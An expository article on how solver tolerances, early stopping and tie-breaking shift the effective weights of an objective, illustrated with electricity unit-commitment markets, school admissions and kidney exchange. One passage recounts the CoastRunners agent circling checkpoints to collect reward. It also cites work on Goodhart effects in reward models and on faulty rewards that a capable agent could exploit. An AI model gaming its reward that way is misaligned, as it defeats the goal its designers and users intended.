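# How approximate optimization changes the weights an objective gives to different values

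## Objectives, weights and solvers that stop short of the best answer

Mathematical optimization is the search for the choice that scores highest, or lowest, among those that a set of rules allows. Electricity grid operators use it to decide how much each power plant produces, kidney exchange programmes use it to match donors with patients, and developers of machine learning systems use it to train their models. The quantity to maximize or minimize is the *objective*. It often adds up several *terms*, such as cost, safety or the benefit to one group of people, each multiplied by a *weight* that sets how much it counts relative to the others. Many real problems are too hard to solve exactly, so people accept an answer whose total is close to the best possible. Such an answer can still strike the wrong balance between the terms, for example by serving one group as well as if someone had raised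 its weight.

The usual form of such an objective is the weighted sum, a method that *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for problems with several goals, traces to Zadeh in 1963:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \sum_i w_i \, z_i(x)$$

Here x is a possible decision, and X is the set of decisions that satisfy the constraints, such as a budget or the capacity of a power line. z_i(x) is the score of decision x on term i, and w_i is the weight of that term. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the ranking of decisions unchanged. The decision in X with the highest total is the *exact optimum*. The *optimizer* is any procedure that searches for it, such as a commercial solver, a planner, a training algorithm or a program that samples several texts and keeps one.

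### Why optimizers stop early

Many problems consist of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept an applicant or turn on a plant. Fifty such decisions allow more than a million billion combinations. The standard form of these problems is an integer program. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences*, point out that finding even one best answer to an integer program is NP-hard in general. This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

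Solvers therefore track the total of the best answer found so far and a bound that no answer can beat. The difference between the two, as a share of the best answer's total, is the *optimality gap*. The widely used solver Gurobi stops by default once the gap falls below 0.01%, according to its manual page *MIPGap*. Gurobi's help article *What is the MIPGap* advises users never to demand a gap of zero, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the last small improvements take exponentially more effort. Even when the gap is 40%, the solver may already have found the exact optimum and spend the rest of the run proving that nothing better exists, so a wide gap does not prove that an answer is bad.

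A solver tolerance that looks negligible for a whole system can still matter to individual participants. *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes a case that followed the launch of a new version of the program that sets the output of power plants every few minutes. In some intervals, the program did not dispatch certain resources to their maximum economic benefit, even though no limit specific to those resources prevented it. For the system as a whole, the discrepancies were minor, typically a few megawatts of one type of reserve. ERCOT and its software vendor ruled out a programming error and traced the problem to the solver's settings and possibly its algorithm. In January 2026, ERCOT cut the gap tolerance from 0.01% to 0.00001% and switched to a different algorithm, and the problems disappeared in testing. Because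 ERCOT made both changes at once, the case does not show how much the tolerance alone contributed.

The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for stopping at a "good enough" option, where the decision maker sets a level of aspiration and takes the first option that reaches it. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways of coping with a problem that is too hard: finding the optimum for a simplified world, or finding a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one. He considered neither approach better in general. His example of simplification was a factory that had to balance the cost of changing its output against the cost of holding stock. Simon and his colleagues assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule easy to compute, but the rule was optimal only for the factory in the model.

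Machine learning adds other reasons to stop. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers, a scoring model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest rating. The search ends at n, however many better answers the model might have written. Training also falls short of its objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide the shortfall of a trained model into three parts that add up:

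- *approximation error*, because a model of limited size cannot represent the best possible function;
- *estimation error*, because training uses a finite sample of the situations that the model will meet;
- *optimization error*, because the training algorithm stops before it reaches the best settings for that sample, often on purpose.

Estimation error is a separate problem from incomplete optimization, because a skewed sample changes the objective the algorithm receives. If a model does badly on a group because the training data contain few of its members, a perfect optimizer would reproduce the problem. A larger *search budget* (the time, samples or steps the optimizer may use) could help when training ended before the model had learned the harder cases.

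### Stated and effective weights

Suppose that two people, A and B, are to share 10 units of some good. Each extra unit is worth less to a person who already has many, and a logarithm expresses this. The task is then to choose the shares a and b, with a + b = 10, that maximize

$$w_A \ln a + w_B \ln b.$$

Engineers use the same formula to divide capacity in computer networks (*A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations*, 2017). Bargaining theorists interpret the weights as the parties' bargaining powers (*Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, 2022).

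A little more for A raises the total at the rate w_A/a, and a little more for B raises it at the rate w_B/b. If the two rates differ, moving some of the good to the person with the higher rate improves the total. At the exact optimum they must be equal, so

$$\frac{w_A}{a} = \frac{w_B}{b}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a : b = w_A : w_B.$$

The shares are proportional to the weights. The rule extends to any number of parties and several limited resources. *A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems* (2015) shows that, in that case, each party's share multiplied by the shadow price of the resources it uses equals its weight.

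With equal weights, the best split is 5:5, which gives a total of ln 5 + ln 5, or about 3.219. If a solver returns 6:4 instead, the total is ln 6 + ln 4, or about 3.178, which is only 1.3% lower. But at 6:4, moving a small amount from A to B would still raise the total, because B's term would gain 0.25 per unit and A's would lose only about 0.17. An exact solver would return 6:4 only if these two rates were equal, which requires A to have 1.5 times the weight of B.

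The *stated weights* are the ones written into the objective, here 1:1. The *effective weights* are the ones under which the returned answer would be best, here 1.5:1. A *value distortion* is a systematic difference between the two that the optimizer causes. Working backwards from a decision to an objective that would justify it is an established technique. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews it, and economists use it to infer the welfare weights behind tax policy.

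The 1.3% figure depends on the unit of measurement. If we count in tenths of a unit, the same two splits differ by 0.5%, because the totals grow while the absolute difference between them stays the same. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01% would not stop at 6:4 in this problem, though one that ran out of time might.

Effective weights can be a range of ratios rather than a single one. If the 10 units are whole objects, such as hospital beds, then 6:4 is the best split for every ratio of w_A to w_B between about 1.22 and 1.87, and 5:5 is the best for every ratio between about 0.82 and 1.22. A solver that returns 5:5 may therefore be exact under weights that differ by a fifth. If the logarithms are dropped, so that the objective is w_A a + w_B b, the range has no upper limit. Everything goes to the person with the larger weight, so 10:0 is the best split whether A's weight is 1% larger or a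 hundred times larger. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that, in linear problems, a decision at a corner of the permitted set is the best one for a whole cone of objectives, and that observing the same decision again does not narrow the cone.

For other answers, no effective weights exist. For example, a 3:3 split that leaves four units unused is not the best under any positive weights, because handing out those units would raise the weighted total. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) explains that some answers waste nothing and still do not maximize any weighted sum. One can still compare such answers with the exact optimum, term by term, to see which terms lost value, but one cannot describe the loss as a change of weights.

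### Four causes of the same split

An outsider who sees only that A received six units and B received four cannot tell why. At least four explanations fit, and the right response depends on which one is true.

| Cause | Objective in use | How 6:4 comes about | Effect of a longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Logarithms, weights 3:2, though the designer meant 1:1 | The solver finds the exact optimum | None |
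| Value distortion | Logarithms, weights 1:1 | The solver serves A first and regularly stops before the shares are even | The split moves toward 5:5 |
| Tie | Plain sum a + b | Every full split scores 10, and the solver's internal order picks one | None |
| Random error | Logarithms, weights 1:1 | The solver stops at 6:4 on some runs and at 4:6 on others | The scatter shrinks |

The standard example of a wrong objective is an AI agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Maier and colleagues cite. The agent earned reward for passing checkpoints and learned to circle endlessly through them instead of finishing the race. It scored well because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure *outer misalignment*. When a trained model falls short of a correct objective, they sometimes call it *inner misalignment*.

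The problem in ERCOT's case clearly came from the optimizer, but it is less clear whether it was a value distortion. ERCOT did not report whether the same kinds of resource lost out each time, so the losses could equally be random error.

A solver's choice among equally good answers is easy to mistake for a distortion of the weights. Demeulemeester and colleagues give the example of a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will enrol only together. The objective is to fill as many places as possible. The school can fill all three by admitting the three single applicants, or by admitting the twins and any one of the others, which makes four optimal answers. With default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always returned the three single applicants, in whatever order the researchers entered the variables. A suitable lottery over the four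 answers would have given each child a 60% chance of a place. All four answers are exactly optimal under the stated weights, and the solvers' internal workings determined which one they returned. Comparing effective with stated weights would therefore not reveal that the twins were always excluded.

Random error can look like any of the others in a single run. Neural network training usually starts from random settings, so a training procedure defines a probability distribution over possible models, as Maier and colleagues describe. The shape of that distribution also depends on details such as the stopping rule. A developer who trains once gets one draw from it. If the draws favour A as often as B, there is no value distortion, but a decision made only once can still favour A at B's expense.

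### How this differs from Goodhart's law

Discussions of optimization in AI more often concern the opposite problem, optimization that is too strong. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, may track the real goal well among ordinary answers but badly among the extreme answers that a strong optimizer finds, in which case more optimization helps at first and later does harm.

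Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in language models, using one reward model as the true standard and a second, trained on the first one's judgments, as the proxy. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the result, true reward first rose with the square root of the distance between the optimized model and the original, and then declined. Aouad and colleagues add that the amount of data behind the proxy limits the gain. With M comparisons between answers to learn from, and a permitted distance K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

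$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more benefit and risks a decline.

In value distortion, by contrast, the objective is assumed to be right and the harm comes from stopping too soon, so a perfect optimizer would remove it. More optimization can still increase the distortion before reducing it. For example, a solver that has split units 3:3 between A and B, with four left to hand out, treats them equally so far. If it then moves to 6:4, the total rises but the split becomes unequal. The split approaches 5:5 only with further search.

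The remedies also conflict. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for stopping optimization early, before the proxy and the true reward diverge. If the objective is correct, stopping early would preserve whatever imbalance the optimizer had produced. ERCOT instead tightened its solver, which makes sense only if the objective is worth following closely.

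The shape of the curve does not settle which problem one has, because a faulty measure does not always produce a late decline, and steady improvement therefore does not show that the measure is sound. Karwowski and colleagues optimized imperfect proxies in a wide range of small simulated environments and found a decline in true reward in only 19.3% of their experiments, although the proxy was imperfect in the rest as well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that this can happen when a proxy overstates the value of every answer by the same amount, since it still ranks the answers correctly.

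A weak optimizer can also hide a bad objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do well on a faulty reward that would lead a highly capable agent to catastrophe. Improving the optimizer in such a case would remove the value distortion but expose the fault in the objective. For general-purpose AI, Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimization on principle, because nobody can tell in advance at what point more of it becomes harmful. Such a limit deliberately leaves some optimization error, which may fall mainly on particular terms or groups.

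## What a near-optimal total leaves undecided

Solvers for problems made of yes-or-no decisions usually stop at a given optimality gap or after a given time. Both rules concern only the total, so they don't determine which terms account for the remaining error. The best-documented case is in electricity markets, where plant owners gain or lose money depending on which of many near-optimal schedules the solver returns.

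### How branch and bound stops

Most solvers for integer programs use *branch and bound*, which splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot contain a better answer. Suppose a town has a budget of 10 and three possible projects. Project A costs 6 and is worth 12 points, B costs 5 and is worth 9, and C costs 5 and is worth 8. A serves the north, while B and C serve the south.

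The solver first allows fractions of projects, which makes the problem easy. The best fractional plan is all of A and four fifths of B, worth 19.2 points, and no plan made of whole projects can beat that. A alone fits the budget and is worth 12, so the gap is 7.2 points, or 60% of the best whole plan so far. The solver then splits the plans into those without B and those with B. Without B, fractional plans are worth at most 18.4 points. With B, the remaining budget can't cover A, but it can cover C, which gives a whole plan worth 17. The gap is now 1.4 points, or 8.2%. A solver with a tolerance of 10% stops here and returns B and C. With a tolerance of zero, it also splits the plans without B and finds nothing better than 17.

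The tolerance doesn't change the answer in this example, but a time limit could. A solver that ran out of time after the first step would return A, which gives nothing to the south, whereas the exact optimum gives nothing to the north.

Electricity grid operators in the United States use both stopping rules. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2020) explains that the operators' software stops when it has proved that a schedule is within the tolerance, when it reaches a time limit, or at whichever of the two comes first. The true shortfall is z_s − z*, where z_s is the cost of the returned schedule and z* is the lowest possible cost. The operator sees only the reported gap, which can be larger than the true shortfall.

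### A limit on the sum only

Suppose an objective's exact optimum is worth 1,000 points, of which safety contributes 10. A solver allowed a 1% gap may return an answer worth 990 points, such as one in which safety contributes nothing and every other term is unchanged.

Larger terms are exposed too, because the gap limits only the net loss. With x* for the exact optimum, x for the returned answer and ε for the permitted gap, the guarantee is

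$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(z_i(x^*) - z_i(x)\bigr) \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x^*).$$

Gains on some terms can offset losses on others. A term that supplies 300 points could fall to 100 within the same 1% if the other terms gain at least 190. A small weight allows a larger loss for the same drop in the total. If safety has a weight of 0.01, then 10 points of the total correspond to 1,000 units of safety. These are the worst cases the guarantee permits, and a solver need not produce them.

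A percentage gap also depends on where the scale has its zero, which is why the figure for the 6:4 split changed with the unit of measurement. In electricity, minimizing the cost of meeting a fixed demand gives the same schedule as maximizing the value of the power minus its cost. Suppose a day's power costs $8 million to produce and is worth $80 million to customers. Wasting $80,000 is then 1% of the cost but only 0.11% of the net value. The percentage is undefined when the optimum is zero, so *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025) defines its relative gap as infinite in that case if the bound is not also zero. Measuring the gap in dollars or points avoids the problem, but someone then has to decide how large a gap is negligible.

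### Why a small loss can hide a large shift in weights

The example of A and B, who share 10 units under equally weighted logarithms, shows how little the total reveals. If the solver gives A 5 + δ units and B 5 − δ, the total is

$$\ln(5+\delta) + \ln(5-\delta) \;=\; \ln(25-\delta^2) \;\approx\; \ln 25 - \frac{\delta^2}{25}.$$

The effective weights are in the same ratio as the shares:

$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} \;=\; \frac{5+\delta}{5-\delta} \;\approx\; 1 + \frac{2\delta}{5}.$$

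The loss in the total therefore grows with the square of the displacement δ, while the effective weights shift in direct proportion to it.

| Split | Loss in the total | Effective weights, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 : 4 | 1.3% | 1.50 : 1 |
| 5.5 : 4.5 | 0.31% | 1.22 : 1 |
| 5.1 : 4.9 | 0.012% | 1.04 : 1 |
| 5.01 : 4.99 | 0.00012% | 1.004 : 1 |

The same holds for any smooth objective F whose optimum lies inside the permitted set. At the optimum the slope of F is zero, since otherwise a small step would improve the total. If k measures how sharply F curves there, a displacement δ costs about kδ²/2. The slope at the returned answer is about −kδ, and for that answer to be the best one, some changes Δw_i in the weights must cancel this slope:

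$$\sum_i \Delta w_i\, z_i'(x^*) \;\approx\; k\delta.$$

The changes in the weights are therefore proportional to δ, and to the square root of the loss. Making the error in the weights ten times smaller requires a loss a hundred times smaller. In the example of A and B, a tolerance of 1% allows effective weights of up to 1.43:1, and a tolerance of 0.01% still allows 1.04:1.

The rule can fail when the objective is linear or the optimum lies on a constraint, because the loss can then grow in direct proportion to the displacement, which makes it easier to notice. On-or-off decisions do not allow small displacements, but many quite different combinations still give almost the same total.

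### The scheduling of power plants

Every day, the operator of a regional grid decides which power plants to run in each hour of the next day and how much each should produce. Engineers call this problem *unit commitment*. The on-or-off decisions make it hard. Starting a plant costs money, a running plant cannot produce less than a minimum output, and a plant that has been switched on or off must stay that way for some hours. In a centrally run market, plant owners submit offers that state these costs and limits, and the operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets demand.

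Minimizing cost gives everyone's money the same weight. With demand fixed, the cheapest schedule also maximizes the sum of generators' profits and consumers' surplus, because payments between them cancel out. In Eldridge and colleagues' formulation, the change in generators' profits, the change in consumers' surplus and the extra cost of a returned schedule, all measured against the optimum, add up to zero. A schedule that costs $400 too much therefore leaves participants $400 worse off in total, but one owner may lose $1 million while others together gain $999,600.

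Such transfers arise easily because of how operators set prices. All running plants at a location receive the same price per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is the cost of supplying one more MWh from the plants in the schedule. Swapping one plant for another can change this price, and therefore the income of every other plant.

When a single utility owned all the plants, a near-optimal schedule only raised the bill slightly. As US states began to open their markets, Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) examined what would happen with many owners in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*. They simulated a week with 17 generating units, using load data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and found that schedules with almost the same total cost gave individual units very different profits. In a companion paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in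 competitive electricity markets*, Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997) reported that the units whose costs often set the price suffered most. Johnson and colleagues also warned that owners who know that small details decide the outcome may misstate their costs to influence it.

Operators at the time used Lagrangian relaxation, which substitutes prices for the shared requirement to meet demand and then repairs the result. Faster computers later made branch and bound practical, and it usually achieved smaller gaps. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, asked whether this would solve the problem. Using one day's actual offers from all 276 dispatchable units in the New England market, and a simplified model without transmission limits, they computed the exact optimum, which cost $8.07 million, and eleven Lagrangian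 solutions that cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more.

In each of the eleven solutions, between 109 and 141 units earned a different surplus (revenue minus the costs stated in the unit's offer) than at the optimum. Solutions further from the optimum did not always affect more units. The solution that affected 141 units was 1.21% from the optimum, while the furthest, at 1.82%, affected 128. One unit that was off in the optimum ran in several of the solutions and lost up to $13,716 because it produced too little to recover its large start-up cost. Another unit mostly kept its optimal schedule but went from a loss of $2,387 to an average gain of $479. Much of its output fell in the hour for which all eleven solutions produced a price more than $45 too high.

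Branch and bound reduced the gap, but prices could still differ widely between near-optimal schedules. While solving the simplified version to optimality, the solver CPLEX found five other schedules. The first cost only $398 (0.005%) more than the optimum, but the price in one hour was $114.95 instead of $59.72. Sioshansi and colleagues also report that no unit's surplus in this schedule changed by more than $0.02 per MWh, including the top-up payments that operators make to cover losses. That is hard to reconcile with the price, because an extra $55 in one hour should raise the average surplus of a plant with constant output by about $2.30 per MWh over the day.

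Their run on the complete New England problem, which includes transmission and bids from buyers, is better evidence. The objective there is total surplus, $10.87 million at the optimum, and CPLEX passed through 38 other solutions before it reached that point. A selection shows how the units fared, again with top-up payments included:

| Solution | Shortfall in the total | Gap | Average change in a unit's surplus, per MWh | Largest change, per MWh |
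|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 13 | $30,960 | 0.28% | $0.25 | $1.04 |
| 17 | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | $6,768 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 27 | $955 | 0.0088% | $0.22 | $4.35 |
| 31 | $306 | 0.0028% | $0.01 | $0.73 |
| 34 | $111 | 0.0010% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | $0.09 | 0.0000008% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

The changes shrink somewhat as the gap narrows, but not steadily. The average change was between $0.44 and $0.76 per MWh in the first 12 solutions and never exceeded $0.27 after that. But between solutions 13 and 34, the average stayed about the same while the gap fell by a factor of about 280. Under the square law for smooth problems, the average would have fallen to about a seventeenth of its value. With on-or-off decisions, tightening the tolerance is therefore a much less reliable way to reduce these changes than the smooth case suggests.

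A later review by the same three researchers, *Three-Part Auctions versus Self-Commitment in Day-ahead Electricity Markets*, describes the objective as relatively "flat" near its optimum, with many feasible schedules of almost equal value. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) searched for different ways to run the plants in a test network for a single period. It found 5 within $100 of the best cost and 50 within $10,000, although 12 of these 55 turned out to be infeasible.

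### Is anyone favoured systematically?

An optimizer distorts values only if it favours some participants in a consistent direction, so large differences between schedules are not enough to show a distortion. Some of the New England results look purely arbitrary. Two units that had submitted identical offers received identical schedules at the optimum, but all five intermediate schedules for the simplified problem treated them differently, which nothing about the units themselves can explain.

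In all eleven Lagrangian solutions in the same paper, generators as a group earned more than at the optimum, by 2.0% to 3.7% before top-up payments, and buyers paid more. In the run on the complete problem, average prices were above the optimal level in 35 of the 38 intermediate solutions. A systematic shift of money from buyers to generators would explain both results. However, all of these schedules are for the same day, and each group of solutions came from a single algorithm, so they are far from 49 independent observations.

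In *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, Sioshansi and Tignor (2012) simulated the New England system for the whole of 2005 with four stopping tolerances: 1%, 0.01% (the default in CPLEX), 0.0001% and zero. The differences in generators' earnings did not cancel out over the year. One generator earned $8.1 million at the exact optimum, $7.3 million with a tolerance of 1% and $13.9 million with 0.01%. Another earned $485,000 instead of $26,000 when the tolerance was 1%. The researchers attribute this to persistence, because a plant that runs on one day is more likely to be on the next morning.

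The year-long results do not show that near-optimal schedules generally favour generators. Compared with the optimum, the average generator lost about $28,000 a year at a tolerance of 1%, gained $43,000 at 0.01% and gained $63 at 0.0001%. Prices in single hours could also be higher or lower than at the optimum. On 16 September, one plant earned $234,000 less with the 0.01% tolerance than at the optimum, although it produced almost the same amount of power. In one afternoon hour, a plant with high running costs set a price of $502 at the optimum, while the price in the near-optimal schedule was $60.

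Some types of plant are more exposed than others. In a regression across the generators, Sioshansi and Tignor found that annual surplus varied more between tolerances for plants that can change their output quickly, run at low levels and switch off again soon. These features are typical of *peaking plants*, which run only when demand is very high. On a hot day, the operator can often either run a peaking plant for an hour or two or start a larger, slower plant earlier in the day, at about the same total cost. But a peaking plant that runs only a handful of hours a year can lose much of its income through one such choice. In *A Fast Relax-and-Round Approach to Unit Commitment for Data Center Own Generation* (2025), for example, two algorithms each switched on 41 units and agreed on all but one. The standard solver chose the smallest peaking plant, which costs $227 to start and is priced at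 $768 per MWh. The faster heuristic chose a larger plant that costs $5,066 to start and is priced at $143 per MWh.

The regression measures how much income varies, so it does not show whether peaking plants lose on average. It suggests that they face a greater risk, which could deter investors even if the average effect were zero, but not that the solver consistently works against them. Some individual plants do show signs of a real distortion. Sioshansi and Tignor list 13 generators with large changes in income, and for eight of them income moved in the same direction at all three non-zero tolerances, compared with about three expected by chance. One generator lost $1,006,000, $417,000 and $342,000 as the tolerance tightened, which is what we would expect if early stopping consistently disadvantages it. The list is too short, and the plants' incomes too closely connected, to settle the matter.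 The simulation also used the offers from one February day for the entire year.

*Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), a study of how the choice of schedule affects owners' revenues under several pricing schemes, describes the choice among near-optimal schedules as random. Optimality gaps of 0.1% or 0.001% are common in practice, according to the study. The choice is random in the sense that nobody picks the winners deliberately, but owners may still have unequal chances, as the twins did in the school example.

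Owners can respond to this uncertainty by committing their own plants instead of leaving the decision to the operator. In *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) report that owners did this in about 41% of all offers in PJM, the largest US market, and for 78% of the running plants in MISO, the Midwestern market. Many do so because the operator's software models their plants poorly, so the figures do not measure distrust of near-optimal schedules. The researchers add that an owner who learned of a cheaper and more favourable schedule could challenge the actual one as arbitrary, but that nobody had yet made this argument in court.

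### Compensation and better prices

Most US operators already pay owners whose plants run at a loss. If a plant's revenue for the day is R and its offered cost is C, it receives a *make-whole payment* of

$$\max\{0,\; C - R\}.$$

Make-whole payments help because a plant that is only just worth running usually needs the payment, and so breaks even whether or not the solver switches it on. In the eleven Lagrangian solutions that Sioshansi and colleagues examined, the average change in surplus per MWh was between $5.57 and $73.66 without make-whole payments and between $0.29 and $0.39 with them. The largest changes in dollars, between $23,556 and $33,641 for a single unit, did not fall at all, because they were windfalls and the payments only remove losses. Buyers pay for the make-whole payments, which can also encourage owners to distort their offers. Eldridge and colleagues cite the case of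 JP Morgan, which agreed to a $410 million settlement over its conduct in the Californian market, as an example of this incentive.

Eldridge and colleagues consider a more thorough remedy, which is to make prices independent of the schedule the solver happens to return. Under the standard method, which they call Restricted pricing, the operator treats the schedule's on-or-off decisions as fixed and computes the cost of one more MWh. Under the alternative, the operator computes prices from a separate version of the problem in which every plant may be partly on, so any two schedules for the same day have the same prices.

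The paper's example has 15 power plants. Five can produce either exactly 25 MW or nothing, at $15 per MWh. The other ten can each produce any amount up to 25 MW, five at $10 per MWh and five at $25. Demand is slightly above 225 MW, so the cheapest schedule uses all the $10 plants, any four of the $15 plants, and a tiny amount from a $25 plant. Restricted pricing sets the price at $25, so each $15 plant that runs earns $250 and the fifth earns nothing. Leaving out a different $15 plant moves $250 from one owner to another without changing the system's total cost. Pricing from the relaxed problem sets the price at $15, so all five earn nothing whether they run or not. This remedy also affects distribution, because it cuts the profit of each $10 plant from $375 to $125.

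The researchers also prove a limit on the redistribution Δ, which they define as the absolute change in consumers' surplus plus the absolute changes in all generators' profits, compared with the optimal schedule. The proof starts from a generator's *lost opportunity cost*, the difference between the most it could earn at the given prices and what it earns under its assigned schedule. If the operator reimbursed this cost in full, every generator would earn its maximum under any schedule, and consumers would bear exactly the extra cost of the worse schedule. In practice operators reimburse only part of it, so a generator's profit can fall short of the maximum by up to its lost opportunity cost.

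Summed over all plants, these shortfalls cannot exceed the cost of the schedule minus L, a lower bound on total cost that follows from the prices. Applying this to both schedules, and to generators and consumers in turn, gives

$$\Delta \;\le\; 2\,(z_s - z^*) + 4\,(z^* - L).$$

The first part depends on how well the solver did, and the second, the *duality gap*, depends on how well prices alone can represent the on-or-off decisions. Operators know neither z* nor the best possible L, so the researchers also derive a limit from the solver's reported gap and the difference between the schedule's cost and that of the relaxed problem. For a schedule that costs $10 million, with a reported gap of 0.01% and a difference of 0.28%, the limit is 2 × $1,000 + 4 × $28,000, or $114,000. The second part accounts for $112,000 of this, so in such a case a better relaxation would lower the limit far more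 than a longer search.

Researchers tested four pricing rules on near-optimal schedules for two sets of cases, one with 96 generators and another, using PJM data, with about 1,000. Every schedule was within 0.1% of the best cost.

| Pricing rule | Which plants may be partly on when the operator computes prices | Average redistribution, 96 generators | Average redistribution, about 1,000 generators |
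|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | None | 10.1% of cost | 0.80% |
| Partial Dispatchable | Those in the schedule | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Loose Dispatchable | All, with a rough relaxation | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Tight Dispatchable | All, with an accurate relaxation | 0.12% | 0.01% |

The results contradict the earlier conclusion that instability is unavoidable unless the operator finds the exact optimum. A partial fix can also make the problem worse, since Partial Dispatchable pricing moved more money than the standard method in the smaller cases. Eldridge and colleagues say MISO's pricing rule resembles Partial Dispatchable pricing.

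Tight Dispatchable pricing approximates *convex hull pricing*, which chooses the uniform prices that minimize producers' lost opportunity costs, as *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) explains. The main objection is that the exact prices are difficult to compute, and *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026) still describes them that way, particularly for large problems that span many periods. Special-purpose methods have made progress. *An Extended Integral Unit Commitment Formulation and an Iterative Algorithm* (2019) found the exact prices in about four minutes instead of three hours on one case the size of MISO's market, without transmission limits. Those prices reduced side payments to $129, from $3,521 under ordinary prices. *Pricing Discrete and Nonlinear Markets With Semidefinite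 Relaxations* (2026) notes that guarantees like the one for redistribution remain relatively rare in this field.

The duality gap is also smaller in some real markets than theory suggests it could be. *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* (2025) found that the gap is often zero in the European auction, especially when fewer bids are all-or-nothing. Prices also differ less between near-optimal and optimal schedules when customers react to prices. In simulations by Sioshansi and Tignor, a modest response, with demand falling 1% when prices rose 10%, reduced the standard deviation of these differences from $4.08 to $1.29 per MWh.

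Operators may come to rely more on approximate schedules. Brody, Foltz and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Transmission Constraints*, expect data centre growth to add many small generators to the problem, and offer a heuristic that schedules a 20,000-node network in seven minutes. Better pricing would protect owners' incomes whichever schedule such a heuristic produced, but it would not change which plants run. Pricing works here because the participants care about money, which the operator can redistribute after the solver stops. A later payment cannot restore a value such as safety if the solver returns a solution that reduces it.

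## How ties and greedy selection decide who is chosen

A longer search can narrow the choice between near-optimal power schedules because they differ slightly in cost, but it doesn't help when options tie exactly.

In the school example from Demeulemeester and colleagues, the solvers always left out the twins, although a lottery over the four best lists of applicants could have given every child a 60% chance. In that lottery, the school picks the list of three single applicants with probability p, and each of the three lists containing the twins and one single applicant with probability q, so p + 3q = 1. The twins get in with probability 3q, and each single applicant with probability p + q. These chances are equal when p = 2q, so p = 40% and q = 20%.

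### Lotteries over equally good answers

Other lotteries over the same four lists give different chances. The table counts each twin as a separate child.

| Lottery | How it works | Each twin | Each single applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every list has the same probability | 75% | 50% |
| Random serial dictatorship | The children come up in random order, and each rules out the lists that exclude them, unless no list would remain | 70% | 53% |
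| Leximin | The smallest chance is as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on | 60% | 60% |
| Nash | The product of the children's chances is as large as possible | 60% | 60% |

The uniform lottery favours the twins only because they appear on three of the four lists, and Demeulemeester and colleagues question whether that is a good reason. How people are counted also matters, since the Nash lottery gives the twins a chance of only 37.5% if they count as one applicant. Choosing a lottery is therefore also a value judgment, although any of the four lotteries is easier to defend than a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

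To find out whose selection depends on a tie, one can solve the problem once, then solve it again for each person with that person's outcome reversed. If the best total stays the same, some of the best solutions include that person and others don't. For n people, this takes at most n + 1 runs, however many best solutions there are.

Some common techniques for speeding up solvers remove tied answers before a lottery can include them. In the school example, the three single applicants are interchangeable, so a programmer might add a rule that admits applicant 2 only if applicant 1 is admitted, and applicant 3 only if applicant 2 is. The school can still fill three places, and the solver has fewer combinations to check. But only two lists remain: the twins with applicant 1, and the three single applicants. Applicant 1 is now certain of a place, so no lottery over these lists can give everyone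 a 60% chance. Demeulemeester and colleagues warn against such *symmetry-breaking* rules, and against *dominance* rules, which keep only the best answers with some convenient property. A rule that every best answer satisfies does no harm, because it removes none of them.

### Kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange programme looks for cycles in which each donor gives a kidney to another donor's patient, and for chains that begin with a donor who has no patient of their own. The usual objective is to maximize the number of transplants, and often many plans achieve the maximum.

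*Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, 2021) counted the plans that achieve the largest possible number of transplants in each of 600 test pools. The pools came from a US and a Canadian dataset and had between 20 and 70 participants, counting each patient and their donor as one. The researchers limited cycles and chains to a length of three, found the maximum number of transplants, and had a program list every plan that reached it. For half of the larger pools, the program could not finish the list within 30 minutes.

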